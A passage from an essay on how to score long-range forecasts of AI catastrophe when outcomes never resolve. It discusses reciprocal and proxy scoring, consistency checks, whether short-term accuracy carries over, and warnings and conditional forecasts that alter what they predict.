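| Brier prizes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal prizes | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the middle estimate, the reciprocal group did clearly better than the lottery group and about as well as the Brier group (p = 0.40). On the second measure, it did slightly worse than the Brier group (p = 0.03). I would give that difference little weight because the second measure, which adds up the squared distances between the outcome and each of a forecaster's five percentiles, is improper. A forecaster can improve her expected score by hiding her uncertainty and moving her 5th and 95th percentiles to the middle.

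The experiment also didn't test the riskiest part of the method, where participants all try to guess one another's guesses. Instead, they tried to match a panel that was itself competing on accuracy. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that this is much closer to proxy scoring.

Jens Witkowski and others proposed proper proxy scoring rules in 2017. The judge replaces the unknown outcome with a stand-in m, such as the median of an expert panel, and gives each forecaster a penalty of (p − m)². A forecaster's expected penalty is lowest when p equals the value she expects m to have. Honest reporting therefore minimizes her expected penalty if she expects the panel to be right on average, even if it is noisy. Suppose she thinks the risk is 20%. She should report 20% if she expects the panel to say 10% or 30% with equal chance, but 5% if she expects it to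 say 5%.

A judge can check a panel for bias by scoring it on questions that resolve, but cannot do this for the catastrophe question. The choice of panel could determine the result. Superforecasters underestimated progress on the tournament's four AI tests by more than the experts did, so a judge who had used superforecasters as the proxy would have penalized some of the better forecasts.

### Checking forecasts against each other

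A judge can find some errors without an outcome or a panel. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance to an event and a 60% chance to its not happening, at least one figure is wrong. Her combined Brier penalty will be 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whatever happens. Saying 50% to both would have made it 0.50, so she could have avoided 0.02 of the penalty.

Daniel Paleka and others turned this idea into a test for AI forecasters in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). They asked language models sets of logically related questions and calculated the guaranteed profit a trader could make by betting against the answers. The more consistent systems tended to have better Brier scores once the questions settled.

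Consistency checks suit long-term risk because they don't need a reference rate. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a 50% chance, says that AGI by then would carry a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100, and puts the total chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 5%. The first two figures imply a total of at least 10%, so she has to change at least one of the three.

But a consistency check can't show which of the conflicting probabilities to change, and a forecaster can pass it and still be badly wrong. All four invented forecasters, A to D, would pass. So would someone who gave every catastrophe a probability of zero, or someone who was certain of doom by 2030 and answered every other question accordingly. Paleka and others found the correlation between consistency and accuracy on ordinary questions that had been resolved, where carelessness probably caused both inconsistency and inaccuracy. The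 correlation may be weaker among careful people who disagree about AI itself.

### Does near-term accuracy carry over?

The most natural substitute is to trust long-run forecasts from people who do well on short-run questions. The tournament was partly designed to test this. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the more accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

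Skill could still be related to estimates of long-run risk. Suppose the real correlation between the two were 0.3, and luck accounted for 80% of the variation in accuracy on the 38 questions. The measured correlation would be about 0.13. With 169 participants, the standard error is about 0.08, so the result would more often than not be statistically insignificant. Many of the questions also had little to do with how a catastrophe might happen. Still, neither the optimists nor the pessimists can cite their overall accuracy in the tournament as a reason to trust their estimates for 2100.

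A short-run question is more useful if people who disagree about the catastrophe also disagree about the question. Suppose an optimist puts the risk of disaster at 5% and a pessimist puts it at 50%. They agree that some warning sign has a 60% chance of appearing by 2028 if the world is heading for disaster and a 20% chance if it isn't. The optimist should then give the sign a 22% chance and the pessimist 40%. The likelihood ratio favors the pessimist by 1.8 if the sign appears and the optimist by 1.3 if it doesn't. Both should also revise their estimates of the risk. If the sign appears, the optimist's should rise from 5% to about 14% and the pessimist's from 50% to 75%.

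They often won't agree on the 60% and the 20%. If the optimist thinks the sign is equally likely either way, seeing it gives her no reason to worry more, and the two end up arguing about what the sign means. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Tetlock and colleagues (2022) suggest also scoring people on how well they predict which questions others will judge most informative. This might help find better warning signs, but it has the same weaknesses as reciprocal scoring.

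### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A forecast of an AI disaster can be valuable because it makes the disaster less likely, but this can also damage the forecaster's record. Suppose an accident has a 30% chance if nobody acts, and a regulator steps in whenever a published forecast is 20% or more, which cuts the chance to 5%. No published forecast can then be correct, because any forecast below 20% leaves the risk at 30% and any other forecast lowers it to 5%. The regulator acts like the opponent in Foster and Vohra's problem, who sees the forecast before choosing the outcome.

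A forecaster who wants the best expected Brier score should say exactly 20%, just enough to trigger the regulator. Her expected penalty is then 0.07, compared with 0.11 if she says 30% and about 0.27 if she says 5%. Proper scoring rules reward honesty only when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, and here it does. A reference rate wouldn't help a forecaster who honestly warned of 30% either. If a judge later sets b at 5%, she will usually score worse than the reference, even though her warning is what lowered the risk to 5%.

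Conditional forecasts don't fully solve this, because only one condition comes true. Suppose a forecaster says 30% if the regulator doesn't act and 5% if it does. If the regulator acts, the judge can score the 5% but has to discard the 30%, which was the warning that mattered.

Conditional forecasts can also mislead people about what works. Karger and colleagues give the example of mask mandates. Governments are more likely to impose a mandate when many people are dying, so a forecaster may expect more deaths with a mandate than without one, even if she is sure that masks save lives. The same thing could happen with a decision to pause the release of an AI model. Suppose half of all models are dangerous, and developers pause 80% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the others. Even if pausing halves the chance of harm in both groups, harm could still be more common among paused models, because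 most of them are dangerous.

| | Harm if released | Harm if paused |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 40% | 20% |
| Other models | 2% | 1% |
| Correct conditional forecast for a model of unknown type | 9.6% | 16.2% |

The forecasts in the last row are correct and would be well calibrated over many models. But developers mostly pause the dangerous models, so a reader who compared the forecasts would wrongly conclude that pausing makes harm more likely.

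Karger and colleagues avoid this by asking what would happen if a policy took effect immediately with everything else unchanged. They asked two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters how eleven policies and two combinations of policies would affect COVID-19 deaths in this way. They had to use reciprocal scoring because nobody can observe how the same country would have fared under the other policy. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* concludes that this second study shows how to run the method but does not test its accuracy.

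Question writers can sometimes ask about the hazard instead of the harm. If a forecaster warns that a model will help users make a weapon, the developer may fix the model before anyone is hurt, but an outside evaluator can still test the original version to determine whether it had the flaw. For minor safeguards, a developer could choose by lottery which of two similar products gets the safeguard first. The choice would then not depend on how dangerous each product seemed, so the difference between the forecasts conditional on having and not having the safeguard would be a forecast of its effect. No developer should do this with a model it believes could cause a catastrophe.
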